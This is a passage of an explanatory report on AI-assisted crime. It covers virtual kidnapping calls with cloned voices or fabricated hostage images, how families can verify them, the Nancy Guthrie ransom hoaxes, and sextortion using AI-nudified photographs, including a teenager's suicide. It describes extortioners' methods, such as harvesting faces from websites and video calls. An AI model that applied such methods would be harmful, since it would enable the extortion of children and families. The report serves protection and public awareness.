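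There appears to be no published count of how many fake hostage pictures still contain such mistakes. Tests with portraits give a rough idea of how realistic generated images have become. Participants in a study by Ivory and colleagues correctly judged whether a face was real or generated 65% of the time. Half of the faces they saw were made with the image generator Adobe Firefly. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, untrained people with ordinary face-recognition ability did worse than guessing, because they tended to mistake generated faces for real ones. Neither experiment asked people to inspect an altered picture of someone they knew. That task is easier in one respect, because a relative can check details against memory and other photographs.

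Training people to spot AI-generated faces has had mixed results. The super-recogniser study improved performance by pointing out typical errors and telling people after each picture whether they were right. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, which had 184 participants, a short session raised accuracy by only 2.79 percentage points compared with an untrained group, and seemed to make people worse at recognising real faces as real.

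A clear mistake is good evidence of fabrication, but a picture without mistakes could still be fake. Genuine pictures can also look wrong. Poor light may hide a tattoo, a mirrored selfie may show it on the opposite arm, or the tattoo may be newer than the family's comparison photograph. Checking several details helps, as does checking whether the relevant part of the body is clearly visible.

Video gives viewers more to examine, but studies disagree on how well people detect fabricated video. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did only slightly better than chance on videos of people talking, and another in which they were right at least 80% of the time about fabricated political speeches. Viewers of political speeches already know how the politicians look and talk, and have time to think about what the politicians are saying. Parents who see a few seconds of a half-lit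 room, as in the Indore case, have less information to judge by.

Image and video detectors work on the same principle as audio detectors, and can also fail on compressed files and output from unfamiliar generators. Messaging apps often compress pictures, and a screenshot is a new file that may lose traces present in the original. The family should therefore keep the original message as well as any screenshot, if the app allows it. Some generators add a watermark, a signal that software can recognise, but a picture without one may still be fake.

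### A genuine clip can come from a hoax

A detector tests whether software produced the clip, which doesn't establish whether someone is holding the family's relative. The student in Bangkok sent real photographs of herself, although no kidnapper was in the room. A stranger might also send a fabricated image of a missing person who is in serious danger for some other reason. Proving the image fake would discredit the demand but wouldn't show that the person was safe.

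An example with assumed numbers shows how little a detector can reveal about whether a kidnapping is real. Suppose that 98% of kidnapping calls are hoaxes, that 30% of the hoaxes use an AI voice, and that real kidnappers always put the hostage on the phone. Suppose also that the detector correctly identifies 90% of synthetic voices and 90% of genuine ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 calls.

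| Type of call | Calls | Detector result: genuine | Detector result: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoax with an AI voice | 2,940 | 294 | 2,646 |
| Hoax with a human voice | 6,860 | 6,174 | 686 |
| Real kidnapping | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| All calls | 10,000 | 6,648 | 3,352 |

The chance that a call is a hoax after a "genuine" result is the number of hoaxes with that result divided by all calls with that result:

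(294 + 6,174) / 6,648 = 97.3%

Before the test, the chance that the kidnapping was fake was 98%. A family that took a "genuine" result to mean that the kidnapping was real would still be wrong about 97 times in 100, mostly because an actor's voice or a recorded scream is genuine human sound. Even a perfect detector wouldn't change this, as the next table shows.

| Assumptions | Chance of a hoax after "genuine" | Chance of a hoax after "synthetic" |
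|---|---|---|
| As above | 97.3% | 99.4% |
| Detector never wrong | 97.2% | 100% |
| Detector wrong 23.5% of the time | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| 90% of hoaxes use AI | 90.7% | 99.8% |
| Only half of the calls are hoaxes | 42.3% | 77.3% |

The third row uses the error rate of Sukhdeve and colleagues' classifier on compressed audio. At that rate, the detector would label the voice synthetic in 47 of the 200 real kidnappings. The last row is closer to the situation of a family whose relative has actually disappeared. If the detector labeled the voice synthetic in their case, there would still be a 23% chance that the kidnapping was real.

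In the original example, a "synthetic" result reduces the chance of a real kidnapping from 2% to 0.6%, which is still just above the level at which the parent in the earlier $5,400 ransom example had reason to pay. Reaching the child through someone the caller doesn't control can reduce that chance to zero, whatever the detector's result.

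## Responding to a kidnapping threat

The surest way to end a virtual kidnapping is to find the supposed hostage. Callers work hard to prevent this, so someone who receives a kidnapping threat should:

1. Bring in a second person, silently if necessary.
2. Have that person attempt independent contact, which means reaching the supposed hostage, or someone with them, by a route the caller doesn't control.
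3. Call the police on another phone.
4. Ask the caller a question that only the hostage could answer.
5. Save every message, picture and phone number.
6. Delay payment until somebody has found the relative or the police are advising the family.

### Finding the relative

A Montana woman named Sampson believed for about 15 minutes that a caller was holding her daughter. Her phone displayed her daughter's number, and she was sure the voice was her daughter's. According to Moneywise, she ran next door to her sister, who secretly called 911 although the caller had told Sampson to contact nobody. The police suggested trying the daughter's workplace, which confirmed that she was there.

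A helper needs to know what to do. With a written note such as "Call Sarah, then the police," Del Mastro's husband would have known to check on their daughter. The helper should also stay off the kidnapper's call, because the threats can frighten the helper too.

The FBI advises people to always try to contact the relative before they consider paying. This applies even when a familiar number appears on the screen, because a criminal who spoofs caller ID doesn't have the relative's phone, and a text to the real number still reaches its owner (Euronews, 2019). The City of Lawrence, Kansas' *October 2025 Edition* (2025) advises residents to use a number they already trust instead of redialing the one that called them.

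If the relative doesn't answer, they may be asleep, driving or in class. The helper can try a school, employer, flatmate or friend. A shared phone location can help in choosing whom to call, but the relative may not be with the phone. In the student cases, criminals had persuaded the supposed hostage to hide and ignore the family, so further calls would have achieved little and the police had to search.

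Police can also check on someone the family can't reach. *Virtual kidnapping*, from the IACP Cyber Center, run by an association of police chiefs, describes how New Jersey officers confirmed that a girl was safe at school before her parents paid $10,000. ConnectSafely's *Quick-Guide to Virtual Kidnapping Scams* suggests that a second person call 911 and let the operator listen to the person making the threat.

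A police response can put people at risk. Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025) describes a case in which officers tracked a phone to the workplace of a woman whose daughter had received a scam call. When the phone's location moved, they made a high-risk vehicle stop, the kind police use when they expect danger. The driver had nothing to do with the call, and the mother was safe. Whoever contacts the police should therefore say that the threat may be a hoax, explain what the family has checked, and call again as soon as somebody finds the relative.

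### Whether to hang up

Official advice differs on whether to end the call. In guidance that the University of Utah reprinted, the FBI recommends hanging up in most cases, and the City of Lawrence tells residents to hang up immediately. Advice in Euronews is to keep the caller talking, perhaps by pretending not to hear, while texting the supposedly kidnapped relative. FBI tips on AARP's website also include trying to reach the relative during the call.

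The main argument for hanging up is that real ransom kidnappings are rare. Los Angeles police said in 2017 that they had received more than 250 reports of virtual kidnapping in two years, or about 125 a year. They typically handled 10 to 15 real kidnappings for ransom a year, including some by relatives and acquaintances. Real kidnappings thus made up between 7% and 11% of the reported cases. Their share of all ransom calls was probably lower, since many people who receive a hoax call never report it.

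Those figures don't show what happens when a family hangs up on a real kidnapper. A kidnapper who wants money has a reason to call back, but a parent can't be sure he will. If a second person is already looking for the relative, staying on the line does little harm and avoids the risk of losing contact. Someone alone with one phone should try texting the relative first. If that fails or the caller notices, hanging up to call the relative is usually better than obeying, because a parent who obeys may stay cut off for hours, as Del Mastro did.

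### Questions, records and delay

The FBI advises people who stay on the line to ask to speak to the relative, and to avoid saying the relative's name or giving away other personal information. They should then ask a question only the relative could answer. The FBI's example is the name of a pet, which is a poor choice for a family that posts about its pets online. A question about a small, unrecorded event is better, such as what went wrong at a particular dinner.

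The caller may refuse to put anyone on the phone, or the voice may only cry. The FBI tips on AARP's website suggest asking the supposed hostage to call back from their own phone, or asking the caller to describe the relative's car. ConnectSafely suggests asking about appearance or clothing. Questions about the car, appearance or clothing are weaker tests because a criminal may find the answers in public photographs, and the family may not have seen what the relative is wearing.

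The FBI asks people who report a virtual kidnapping to include phone numbers, payment details, messages, audio and any proof-of-life pictures. If an app blocks screenshots, a second phone can photograph the screen. Saving evidence should not delay the search for the relative.

A parent can gain time by agreeing to cooperate without sending anything. Scambusters' *What FBI advises to reduce the risk* lists FBI suggestions such as repeating the demand and saying you are writing it down. Firstpost's *Police and US Federal authorities issue a warning* describes a father who bargained callers down from $1 million to $350. Meanwhile, he flagged down police officers in Torrance, California, who confirmed by phone that his children were at school, and he paid nothing.

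A falling ransom is a warning sign that the kidnapping may be fake, but it also makes paying more tempting. At $350, the parent in the earlier ransom example would have reason to pay even if the chance of a real kidnapping were only 0.035%. This assumes, however, that the demands stop after one payment, and Del Mastro's callers kept asking for more money. Families who have already paid should contact the bank or transfer company at once.

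### Code words

The FBI, the City of Lawrence and many other advisers recommend that relatives agree on a code word in advance so that they can confirm who is speaking. Euronews suggests choosing a word that nobody could guess from social media and telling the caller to get it from the child. This works even if the caller won't let the child speak, since a real kidnapper can pass on the question and the answer.

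A family's code word should be unrelated to pets, schools, streets or birthdays, and easy for the youngest child to remember and say. Agreeing on it in person is safest, because anyone who gets into a family chat can search the old messages. The parent must ask for the word without saying it or giving hints. If anyone uses it while a stranger might be listening, the family should choose a new one.

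The most common problem with a family code word is probably that people forget it, especially if they agreed on it once, years ago. A terrified child may also be unable to recall it, or a kidnapper may not let the child answer. Families can practise the word occasionally and keep a private question as a backup.

A correct code word identifies the speaker but doesn't prove that they have been kidnapped. A student hiding on the orders of a scammer posing as a police officer would know the family's code word, and so would a son who staged his own kidnapping to pay gambling debts.

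An example with assumed numbers shows how much a correct or failed answer reveals. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ransom calls are real, which is within the Los Angeles range. If real hostages answer a private question correctly 80% of the time and hoaxers 2% of the time, 80 real calls and 18 hoaxes will produce a correct answer. The chance that a call with a correct answer is real is then:

80 / (80 + 18) = 82%

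| Test | Real hostages who pass | Hoaxers who pass | Chance of a real kidnapping after a pass | Chance after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private question | 80% | 2% | 82% | 2% |
| Question with an answer on social media | 80% | 30% | 23% | 3% |
| Code word that frightened children often forget | 50% | 2% | 74% | 5% |

If the speaker can't give the family's code word, a hoax is more likely, but there is still a 2% to 5% chance that the kidnapping is real. The family should therefore keep looking for the relative, whether or not the speaker gives the right word.

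The FBI recommends that families agree on a code word but cites no test of the practice, so the advice rests on reasoning. Researchers could test part of it by phoning families without warning six months after they choose a word and asking for it. This would show how often people forget the word, but not how terror affects a child's ability to recall it.

### Whether warnings change what people do

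The ADM+S Centre's *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2026) describes an Australian project that developed and tested teaching materials about voice scams, including online tools, printed cards and guides for workshop leaders. In workshops with digital mentors and other facilitators, the researchers found that people often learn about AI best through trusted local networks, such as libraries and community groups. Their summary gives no figures on whether people who used the materials were more likely to hang up, call a relative or refuse to pay.

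A trial of kidnapping warnings needs to measure those actions, because people may remember a warning and still obey a caller. The student who staged her abduction in Bangkok had attended anti-scam courses. Her case shows that education can fail, but not how many other students the courses protected. In a fair trial, researchers would randomly choose who receives the warning, wait several weeks, and then stage a mild emergency with people who had agreed to take part. They should also count how often people refuse to help a relative who really needs it.

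### The disappearance of Nancy Guthrie

A family that has learned to expect hoaxes could dismiss a real abduction. A case in Arizona shows how investigators can reject false demands without concluding that the missing person is safe.

Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of the US television host Savannah Guthrie, disappeared from her home near Tucson in February 2026. Her family last saw her on the evening of 31 January. When she missed church the next morning, they went to the house and found her wallet, phone, hearing aid, medication and car. Her blood was near the porch, according to the *Criminal Complaint* (U.S. District Court, District of Arizona, 2026) that prosecutors filed against a man who later harassed the family. This evidence made an abduction likely before anybody asked for money.

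On 2 February, the Tucson television station KOLD received a ransom note through its online tip form; Court TV's *'We never intended to hurt her'* (2026) gives the text. The writer demanded $4 million in bitcoin by 5 p.m. on 5 February, rising to $6 million by 9 February, and threatened to kill Guthrie if nobody paid. The writer also ruled out any further contact or negotiation, so the family had no direct way to ask for proof of life.

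Guthrie's children responded with a video on 4 February. Savannah said that "voices and images are easily manipulated" and asked for proof that their mother was alive and that the kidnapper had her. The next day Heith Janke, head of the FBI's Phoenix office, told reporters that "we can't just take a video and trust that that's proof of life". Ortutay and White (2026), in *Savannah Guthrie's demand for mom's 'proof of life' is complicated*, noted that police had not reported receiving any deepfakes of Guthrie. The possibility of an AI-generated fake still affected what the family could accept as proof.

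A second note reached KOLD on 6 February. The writer claimed that Nancy Guthrie had died shortly after the abduction, probably of a heart problem. In another video, a week after the family last saw Nancy, Savannah said they had received a message and would pay (OPB, *Nancy Guthrie search enters its second week as a purported deadline looms*, 2026).

### Derrick Callella and the other false demands

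Shortly after the family's video on 4 February, Guthrie's daughter Annie and son-in-law each received a text asking whether they had got the bitcoin and saying the sender was waiting for the transaction. About three minutes later, the sender called a family member for nine seconds. The FBI traced the texts through an internet phone app to the California home of Derrick Callella, 42, and arrested him the next day. He admitted sending the texts and said he had followed the case on television, found the family's details online and wanted to see if they would respond.

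Prosecutors initially charged a California man with transmitting a ransom demand and with harassment (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, *California Man Charged with Transmitting a Demand for Ransom*, 2026). On 2 July he pleaded guilty to two counts of harassment. He admitted that he knew about the earlier demand and meant to harass the family by seeking information about the investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, *California Man Pleads Guilty to Harassment in Connection with Ransom Demand*, 2026).

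*Nancy Guthrie Case* (Ray, 2026) reports that a judge sentenced Callella on 31 August to two concurrent five-year terms of probation. According to ABC15's *Man sentenced to 5 years probation for Nancy Guthrie ransom hoax*, Callella partly blamed methamphetamine addiction, and the judge hoped that long probation would keep him off drugs. His texts named no sum and gave no payment address, although news reports often say he wrote a fake ransom note. The texts were plausible only because the public already knew about the first demand, and investigators found no link between him and that demand.

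Others tried to exploit the case. In April, a retired FBI agent, Jennifer Coffindaffer, received four emails demanding bitcoin for Guthrie's return. The price fell from 25 bitcoin to two, according to IBTimes UK's *Nancy Guthrie Ransom Emails Demanded 25 Bitcoin* (2026). Coffindaffer passed the emails to the FBI. In June, the celebrity news site TMZ received a message from someone who claimed to know the kidnappers and to have video of one of them with Guthrie.

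Officials have given conflicting accounts of the two February notes. On 30 June an unnamed FBI official told Reuters (in The Jerusalem Post, 2026) that the FBI did not believe these notes or the June message were genuine. The FBI had deposited a small amount of cryptocurrency as the first note instructed, and nobody took it. The next day the FBI said publicly that some demands were extortion attempts "without legitimacy" but that others might be genuine. It was still investigating a kidnapping for ransom, FOX 10 Phoenix's *Nancy Guthrie case* reported.

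The untouched money is weak evidence about who wrote the notes. A fraudster would also have had a reason to take it, while a real kidnapper might have left it for fear of being traced or to hold out for the full amount. The official said the FBI had also used other methods but didn't describe them. On 31 July the sheriff's department published both notes in the hope that someone would recognise the writing style, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Authorities release early ransom note in Nancy Guthrie case* (2026). Identifying the writer would help whether they were a kidnapper or a hoaxer.

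Guthrie was still missing in early November 2026, and investigators had named no suspect. They had released doorbell footage of an armed, masked person at her home but had not identified the person. CP24's *Authorities rule out new ransom note as not credible* (2026) reports that they rejected a new ransom text on 28 September. Officials did not believe that human remains found in the desert in August were connected to the case. *Nancy Guthrie case update as investigators explore DNA analysis* (Commander, 2026) reports that investigators flew to Florida in October to discuss further DNA analysis with laboratory scientists.

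### What still counts as proof of life

In NHPR's *How the use of AI and 'deepfakes' plays a role* (2026), Joseph Lestrange, who spent 32 years in law enforcement, said a hostage could once prove they were alive by posing with that day's newspaper or talking on the phone. Criminals can now fabricate both. He said federal laboratories have effective tools for examining such material, but their work takes time, and local police may not have the same tools.

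A live answer to an unpredictable private question is stronger evidence than a voice or photograph, because it requires knowledge that voice cloning and photo editing don't supply. The question should be new each time, since a captor could make a hostage answer predictable ones in advance and use the replies after the hostage's death. Several questions from different relatives are better than one, because an acquaintance or someone with stolen messages might know the answer to any single question.

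If the captor won't talk, the family could ask the question in a public appeal and the captor could answer privately. Hoaxers would see the question too, so the answer must not have appeared in news coverage or online. Callella's texts show how little a stranger needs to know to sound involved in a famous case. The sender of the June message claimed to have video but offered no such test.

A correct answer shows that the hostage was probably alive when they gave it and that the sender could reach them, but not that the captor will release them after payment. A wrong answer, or none, is harder to interpret when the hostage is ill, confused or very young. Guthrie was 84 and had been taken without her hearing aid, so even a captor willing to put her on the phone might have struggled to get an answer from her.

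## Blackmail with fabricated sexual images

An extortioner can send a fabricated nude to other people even if the victim knows it is fake. The victim therefore can't end the threat by finding out the truth, as they can in a virtual kidnapping by phoning the supposed hostage.

### Starting from an ordinary photograph

Sextortion with real images begins with a deception that takes time and some skill. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and blocks sexual images of children, runs Report Remove with the helpline Childline. Under-18s can use the service to have sexual images of themselves taken down. IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* describes criminals who propose exchanging nude pictures with boys, who often think they are talking to someone about their own age. Once a boy has sent a picture, the criminal turns aggressive and demands money. Some criminals put the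 picture in a collage with the boy's face and a list of his contacts, and add text falsely calling him a rapist or a paedophile.

When an offender has to persuade someone to send a sexual image, the victim has at least one chance to refuse. A nudify tool removes that chance, and IWF's analysts report that offenders now make fake explicit images of young people who have shared nothing sexual.

Some extortioners still pose as a romantic interest but no longer need the victim to undress. *Scammers using deep fake nude images to demand money from victims* (Cabael, 2024) describes a 21-year-old Singaporean, called John in the article, who met "Janice" on a dating app. She insisted on a video call. John then learned from a friend that somebody had sent the friend a nude photograph with John's face on another man's body. At least three other men in Singapore had similar experiences. A video call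 gives an extortioner a recent, well-lit view of the victim's face, and a few days of friendly conversation can reveal who the victim's friends are.

### Why a picture known to be fake still works

Knowing that the picture is fake doesn't protect the victim from what others may think. Suppose an extortioner sends it to 200 of the victim's contacts and nine in ten recognise it as fake. Twenty people still believe it, the other 180 have seen a sexual picture with the victim's face on it, and any of the 200 can forward it.

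Those contacts also have little to check the picture against. A family that receives a fake hostage photograph can look for a missing scar or tattoo. Classmates and colleagues know the victim's face, which is real in a nudified picture, but they seldom know what the victim's body looks like.

A victim's denial may not persuade people who see the picture, because someone whose real picture had leaked would also have reason to deny it. The victim's best evidence may be the photograph the extortionist started from. If a holiday snapshot shows the same face with the same expression and lighting, the nude was very likely made from it. Finding the snapshot and explaining the match takes time, and the extortionist can send the nude to everyone at once.

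### Elijah Heacock

Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old from Glasgow, Kentucky, died by suicide on 28 February 2025. An extortioner had sent him fabricated images of himself, some of them sexually explicit, and demanded $3,000 to keep them private, according to WKU Public Radio's *There's never enough money that can be sent for this to stop* (2025). Heacock sent $50, and the extortioner replied that it wasn't enough. That night Heacock asked his best friend, who had $8 in his payment app, to lend him money but didn't say what it was for.

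CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes* reports that the teenager's parents found the messages on his phone and had never heard the word "sextortion". His father said that he hadn't been depressed and had been looking forward to the tennis and track seasons. In March 2025 investigators were still examining what part the extortion had played in his death, and the FBI was looking into the case. In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline at any time.

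News reports differ on who concluded that AI made the images. WKU Public Radio reported that a search of the phone found AI-generated images, but didn't name anyone who had analysed them. NewsNation's *Teen dies by suicide after scam involving AI-generated images* attributes the claim to his parents. *Elijah Heacock*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, calls the images "purportedly" AI-generated. On the scale used for the kidnapping cases, this is saved material without a published expert analysis. It is better evidence than exists for the American voice cases, because investigators have the pictures and can compare them with Heacock's ordinary photographs. If the FBI finds the extortioner, a seized device could show whether AI made the images.

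### Repeated demands in Delhi

A 19-year-old woman in Delhi received a WhatsApp message containing an obscene picture with her face in it. The sender told her to continue the conversation with a Snapchat account in a man's name and demanded 30,000 rupees to delete the picture. Her family paid. Several months later, in February 2026, he demanded more, and she bargained him down to 10,000 rupees. He then asked for more money and for the contact details of other young women. She refused, the threats continued, and she went to the police, who arrested a 30-year-old man on 4 June.

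IANS's *Cyber extortionist arrested for blackmailing women using AI-morphed images* (2026) reports that, according to police, the suspect posed as an employer, collected young women's CVs and asked them to join video calls to verify their identity. He allegedly took screenshots of the calls and used AI tools to turn them into obscene images. The requests would have seemed normal because job applicants expect to send a CV and show their face on a call. A CV also contains a phone number and a work history.

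The public evidence that the man used AI is the police account, which seems to draw on his interrogation. The case therefore resembles the one in Gorakhpur, where police said that a student had used AI to make a picture of himself as a hostage. Officers seized a phone, a SIM card and a router, but they have not announced what the phone contained. It could provide much stronger evidence if it still holds the screenshots and the altered versions. The man had been arrested twice before, in 2022 and 2023, in cases involving extortion, sexual harassment and stalking, so he may have blackmailed people before he used AI.

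The woman's two payments show why paying for deletion is a bad bargain. Someone who pays to have a real picture deleted can't check that the extortioner has kept no copy. Deleting a fabricated picture would achieve little, because the extortioner could make another from the same screenshot. He also asked for other women's details, which would have given him new victims who already had a friend in common.

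### One picture with a hundred faces in Singapore

The extortion emails sent to Singapore officials in November 2024 required far less work per victim. They went to more than 100 people and mailboxes across over 30 government agencies, and threatened to publish a compromising video unless the recipient paid 50,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar. Each email included a supposed screenshot from the video. According to MDDI's *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service* (2024), a statement from Singapore's digital ministry, the texts and pictures were identical except for the face. The faces seemed to come from public sources such as LinkedIn. Members of Hong Kong's Legislative Council had received similar emails a few days before, and staff at Singapore's public hospitals and clinics also received them, according to the Ministry of Health's *Statement on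 Extortionary Emails Sent to Staff of Public Healthcare Institutions* (2024).

One official alone would have had trouble proving that the screenshot was fake, but a hundred officials could prove it easily by comparing their emails, because they could not all have been in the same room in the same pose. The comparison doesn't establish that the sender used AI, since ordinary photo-editing software can also put a new face on an existing picture. The ministry called the pictures deepfakes, while the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Extortionary Emails* (2024) called them "manipulated screenshots" and mentioned AI only as one technology that makes such extortion easier.

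An earlier wave of these threats came by post. In March and April 2024, Singapore police received more than 170 reports of letters containing an obscene photograph of a couple with the recipient's face pasted on, along with instructions to write to an email address. Singapore Police Force's *12 Persons Investigated Following Police Investigations Into Extortionary Mails Involving Manipulated Photographs* (2024) describes one 50-year-old who replied and lost S$20,000. Police investigated 12 people and seized electronic devices, but they suspected the group of supplying bank accounts and SIM cards to overseas syndicates, so the devices may contain no evidence of how the pictures were made.

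None of the officials had reported losing money by 28 November, two days after the first emails, but this is weak evidence that the scheme failed. If one recipient in 1,000 paid the full amount, the sender would earn an average of $50 per email, yet there would be about a 90% chance that nobody in a group of 100 paid. Anyone who paid would also have had a reason not to report it.

The police and the ministry advised the public never to share provocative pictures of themselves. This helps protect against sextortion with real images, but it would not have helped anyone whose face the sender had taken from a professional profile.

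### A school and its pupils' photographs

In 2026 criminals used the same approach against a British secondary school. They took pictures of pupils from its website, used AI to turn the pictures into sexual images, sent these to the school and threatened to spread them unless it paid. UK Safer Internet Centre's *Schools given advice on image safety to keep ahead of threat* (2026) reports that the police asked the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) for help and that its analysts confirmed about 150 of the images as child sexual abuse material. The analysts then added digital fingerprints of the images to a list that technology companies use to block them.

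This is better evidence of fabrication than the public has in the Heacock, Delhi or Singapore cases, because trained analysts examined the files and knew where the original photographs came from. How they established that AI had made the changes is not public. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), IWF generally labels an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes. It also uses two tests that do not depend on the picture itself, which are whether the victim says it is AI and whether its creator has left information about how AI was used.

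Unlike other targets, a school can be made to pay on behalf of people who may not know about the threat. It has a budget and a duty to protect its pupils, and one demand can cover more than a hundred pictures. The pupils and their parents have no control over whether it pays. The UK Safer Internet Centre warned that staff and adult pupils are also possible targets.

It is hard to tell how many schools have faced such demands. The group of British child-protection organisations behind the guidance said in May 2026 that these incidents did not yet appear to be widespread. A few days later, The Independent's *UK schools blackmailed with sexualised AI deepfakes of pupils, experts warn* (2026) reported that nearly a quarter of 250 teachers surveyed said their school had "already been affected". Both can be true if "affected" includes pupils making fakes of each other, which is a serious problem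 but not blackmail by criminals. Schools Week's *More schools fear blackmail over pupil images posted online* reports that a law firm which advises more than 1,300 schools was "absolutely inundated" with questions, but these followed news of the first case and reflect concern rather than the number of cases. PetaPixel's *UK Schools Told to Remove Children’s Photos* (2026) says experts have advised schools to take pupils' photographs off their websites.

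### What the official figures count

No official total separates blackmail with fabricated images from blackmail with real ones. The FBI gives ages for 64,283 of the more than 75,000 sextortion submissions that IC3 received in 2025.

| Age | Submissions | Share of those with an age | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | 17.6% | $1.3 million | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | 34.3% | $7.3 million | $330 |
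| 30–39 | 11,855 | 18.4% | $8.1 million | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | 12.1% | $6.5 million | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | 8.0% | $6.2 million | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | 9.5% | $14.9 million | $2,433 |

Public warnings focus on teenagers, but more than 80% of the people in the table were 20 or older. Teenagers may still face a risk close to that of people in their twenties, because the youngest group in practice covers only about seven years of age and children may be less likely to complain to the FBI. The average loss rises with each age group, and people over 60 account for a third of the money lost. These losses are a poor measure of distress because older people have more money to lose, while a $50 loss may be everything a child had.

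The table doesn't show how many of these people faced a fabricated image. Across all types of crime, IC3 labelled 355 complaints from people aged 17 or under as AI-related. Even if all of them concerned extortion, they would be 7% of the 5,151 extortion complaints from that age group.

In the United Kingdom, the share of children who report fakes is much higher. Report Remove received 1,894 reports in 2025, and 21% included at least one image that the child believed to be faked. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 397 such reports for all of 2025 and 420 for the first half of 2026, more than double the monthly rate. Part of the increase may come from greater awareness of the service, which IWF thinks helped raise the 2025 total.

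Report Remove's form lets children say whether they think an image is fake, while IC3 counts a complaint only if it happens to mention AI. This difference alone could explain much of the gap between the British and American figures. The British figure also includes fakes made with ordinary editing software and cases where nobody demanded anything. It relies on children's answers, and although children generally know whether they posed for a picture, one who is embarrassed about having sent a real one may say it is fake.

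The share of British sextortion that involves fakes is unclear from IWF's published figures. IWF analysts confirmed illegal images in 1,175 of the 2025 reports. Of these, 394 mentioned sextortion and 221 contained images that the child said were faked. IWF has not published how many reports fall into both groups, so the share of confirmed sextortion reports involving fakes could be anywhere from zero to 56%.

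The growth in sextortion itself is easier to establish, although newspapers have misreported it. The Independent's *Record number of children reporting online sextortion in UK, data reveals* (2026) described the 394 cases as a 23% increase on the year before. IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026) shows that 23% was actually sextortion's share of confirmed reports in 2024, which rose to 34% in 2025. IWF's *‘On-demand premium access’ to children’s suffering* puts the increase in cases at 127% and notes that some of the children were only seven to ten years old. By October 2026, the year's reports had already passed the 2025 total, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

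In the United States, reports of financial sextortion of children also rose steeply before nudify tools became as easy to use as they are now. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 10,731 reports in 2022 and 26,718 in 2023, according to Good Morning America. These totals cover all financial sextortion, so they don't show how much of the increase involved generated images.

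### Boys in the blackmail figures, girls in the fakes

The sex of the victims is another clue to how much of the blackmail relies on fakes. Boys accounted for 98% of Report Remove's sextortion reports in 2025. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that girls accounted for 97% of the AI-generated abuse images IWF found that year. The figures describe largely different crimes. Most of the generated images appear to come from people who want to view or share them, while the blackmailers mainly want money and have found that teenage boys will respond to an offer to swap pictures.

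Counts of AI-generated abuse images are a bad guide to how common blackmail is. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the IWF found 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The increase shows that the tools are widely used, but extortioners may not have made any of those images.

If blackmailers stopped needing the lure, they would have less reason to concentrate on boys, and boys' share of sextortion victims should fall. So far it has fallen only slightly, from 98% in 2025 to 95% in the figures published in October 2026. This suggests most of the sextortion reported to the service still begins with an exchange of real pictures, though extortioners could also be using fakes against boys, as happened to Heacock. Attacks on schools would change the pattern faster, because a school's website shows girls as well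 as boys.

### Shame and silence

Shaun Friel, the director of Childline, said that the fear and isolation "can feel overwhelming" for many of the blackmailed children who contact its counsellors, and that they often struggle to tell an adult they trust. The collages that criminals send to boys make this worse because they include an accusation of rape, which a boy must also reveal if he shows the collage to his father.

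Victims can feel ashamed of a fabricated sexual image even though they have done nothing. Unlike guilt, which people feel about something they have done, shame depends more on how they think others see them, and a convincing fake can change that. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC, which runs Childline, said in August 2026 that children who call about fake or AI-generated sexual images of themselves are often "frightened, ashamed, and unsure where to turn".

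Victims of a fake also have to fear that nobody will believe them. A teenager who tells a parent has to persuade the parent that the picture is fake, and may expect to fail if it looks realistic. With a real picture, the teenager has to admit to sending it. In both cases silence seems safer in the short term, but it leaves the victim discussing the problem only with the extortioner.

Heacock contacted a friend that night, but only to ask for money, so the friend had no way of knowing he was in danger. His father later said that Heacock might have felt less pressure if he had known there are things a victim can do. The woman in Delhi was less isolated, because her family knew about the first demand and paid it. The extortion continued after they paid, but she eventually reported it.

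Much of this evidence comes from people who work with victims who ask for help. Children who tell nobody may be more ashamed than those who call Childline, or they may have ignored the threat and forgotten it. Public cases have a different bias, since they are known mostly because a family chose to speak after a death. One death shows that a fabricated image can be part of a fatal crisis, but not how large the risk is for other victims.

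### Whether a fabricated image does less harm

A fabricated image may do less harm than a real one, because the victim hasn't trusted someone who betrayed them, has no decision to regret, and can truthfully say that the picture is fake. People may also become more willing to believe that denial as they learn how easily software makes such pictures. The Singapore emails fit this view, since more than 100 recipients reported them and none had reported paying. But those recipients had advantages that a teenager alone with a phone lacks. They were adults with an employer's support, the message was obviously mass-produced, and many of them knew that colleagues had received the same one.

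IWF's *Professionals working with children given ‘vital guidance’* describes a guide, written with Britain's National Crime Agency, which tells professionals to give AI-generated abuse images "the same level of care, urgency and safeguarding response" as any others. This is a sound rule for a teacher or a police officer, who can't wait to find out how someone made a picture before helping the child in it. But the guide only covers how to respond, so it is not evidence that victims of fake and real images suffer equally.

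A fake could in some respects do more harm than a real picture, because the extortioner can choose what it shows. IWF placed 65% of the AI-generated abuse videos it found in 2025 in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other illegal videos, according to its *New guidance for parents and carers* (2026). As far as anyone knows, most of those videos were not made for blackmail, but blackmailers can use the same tools. A victim's only precaution against another fake would be to have no photographs online.

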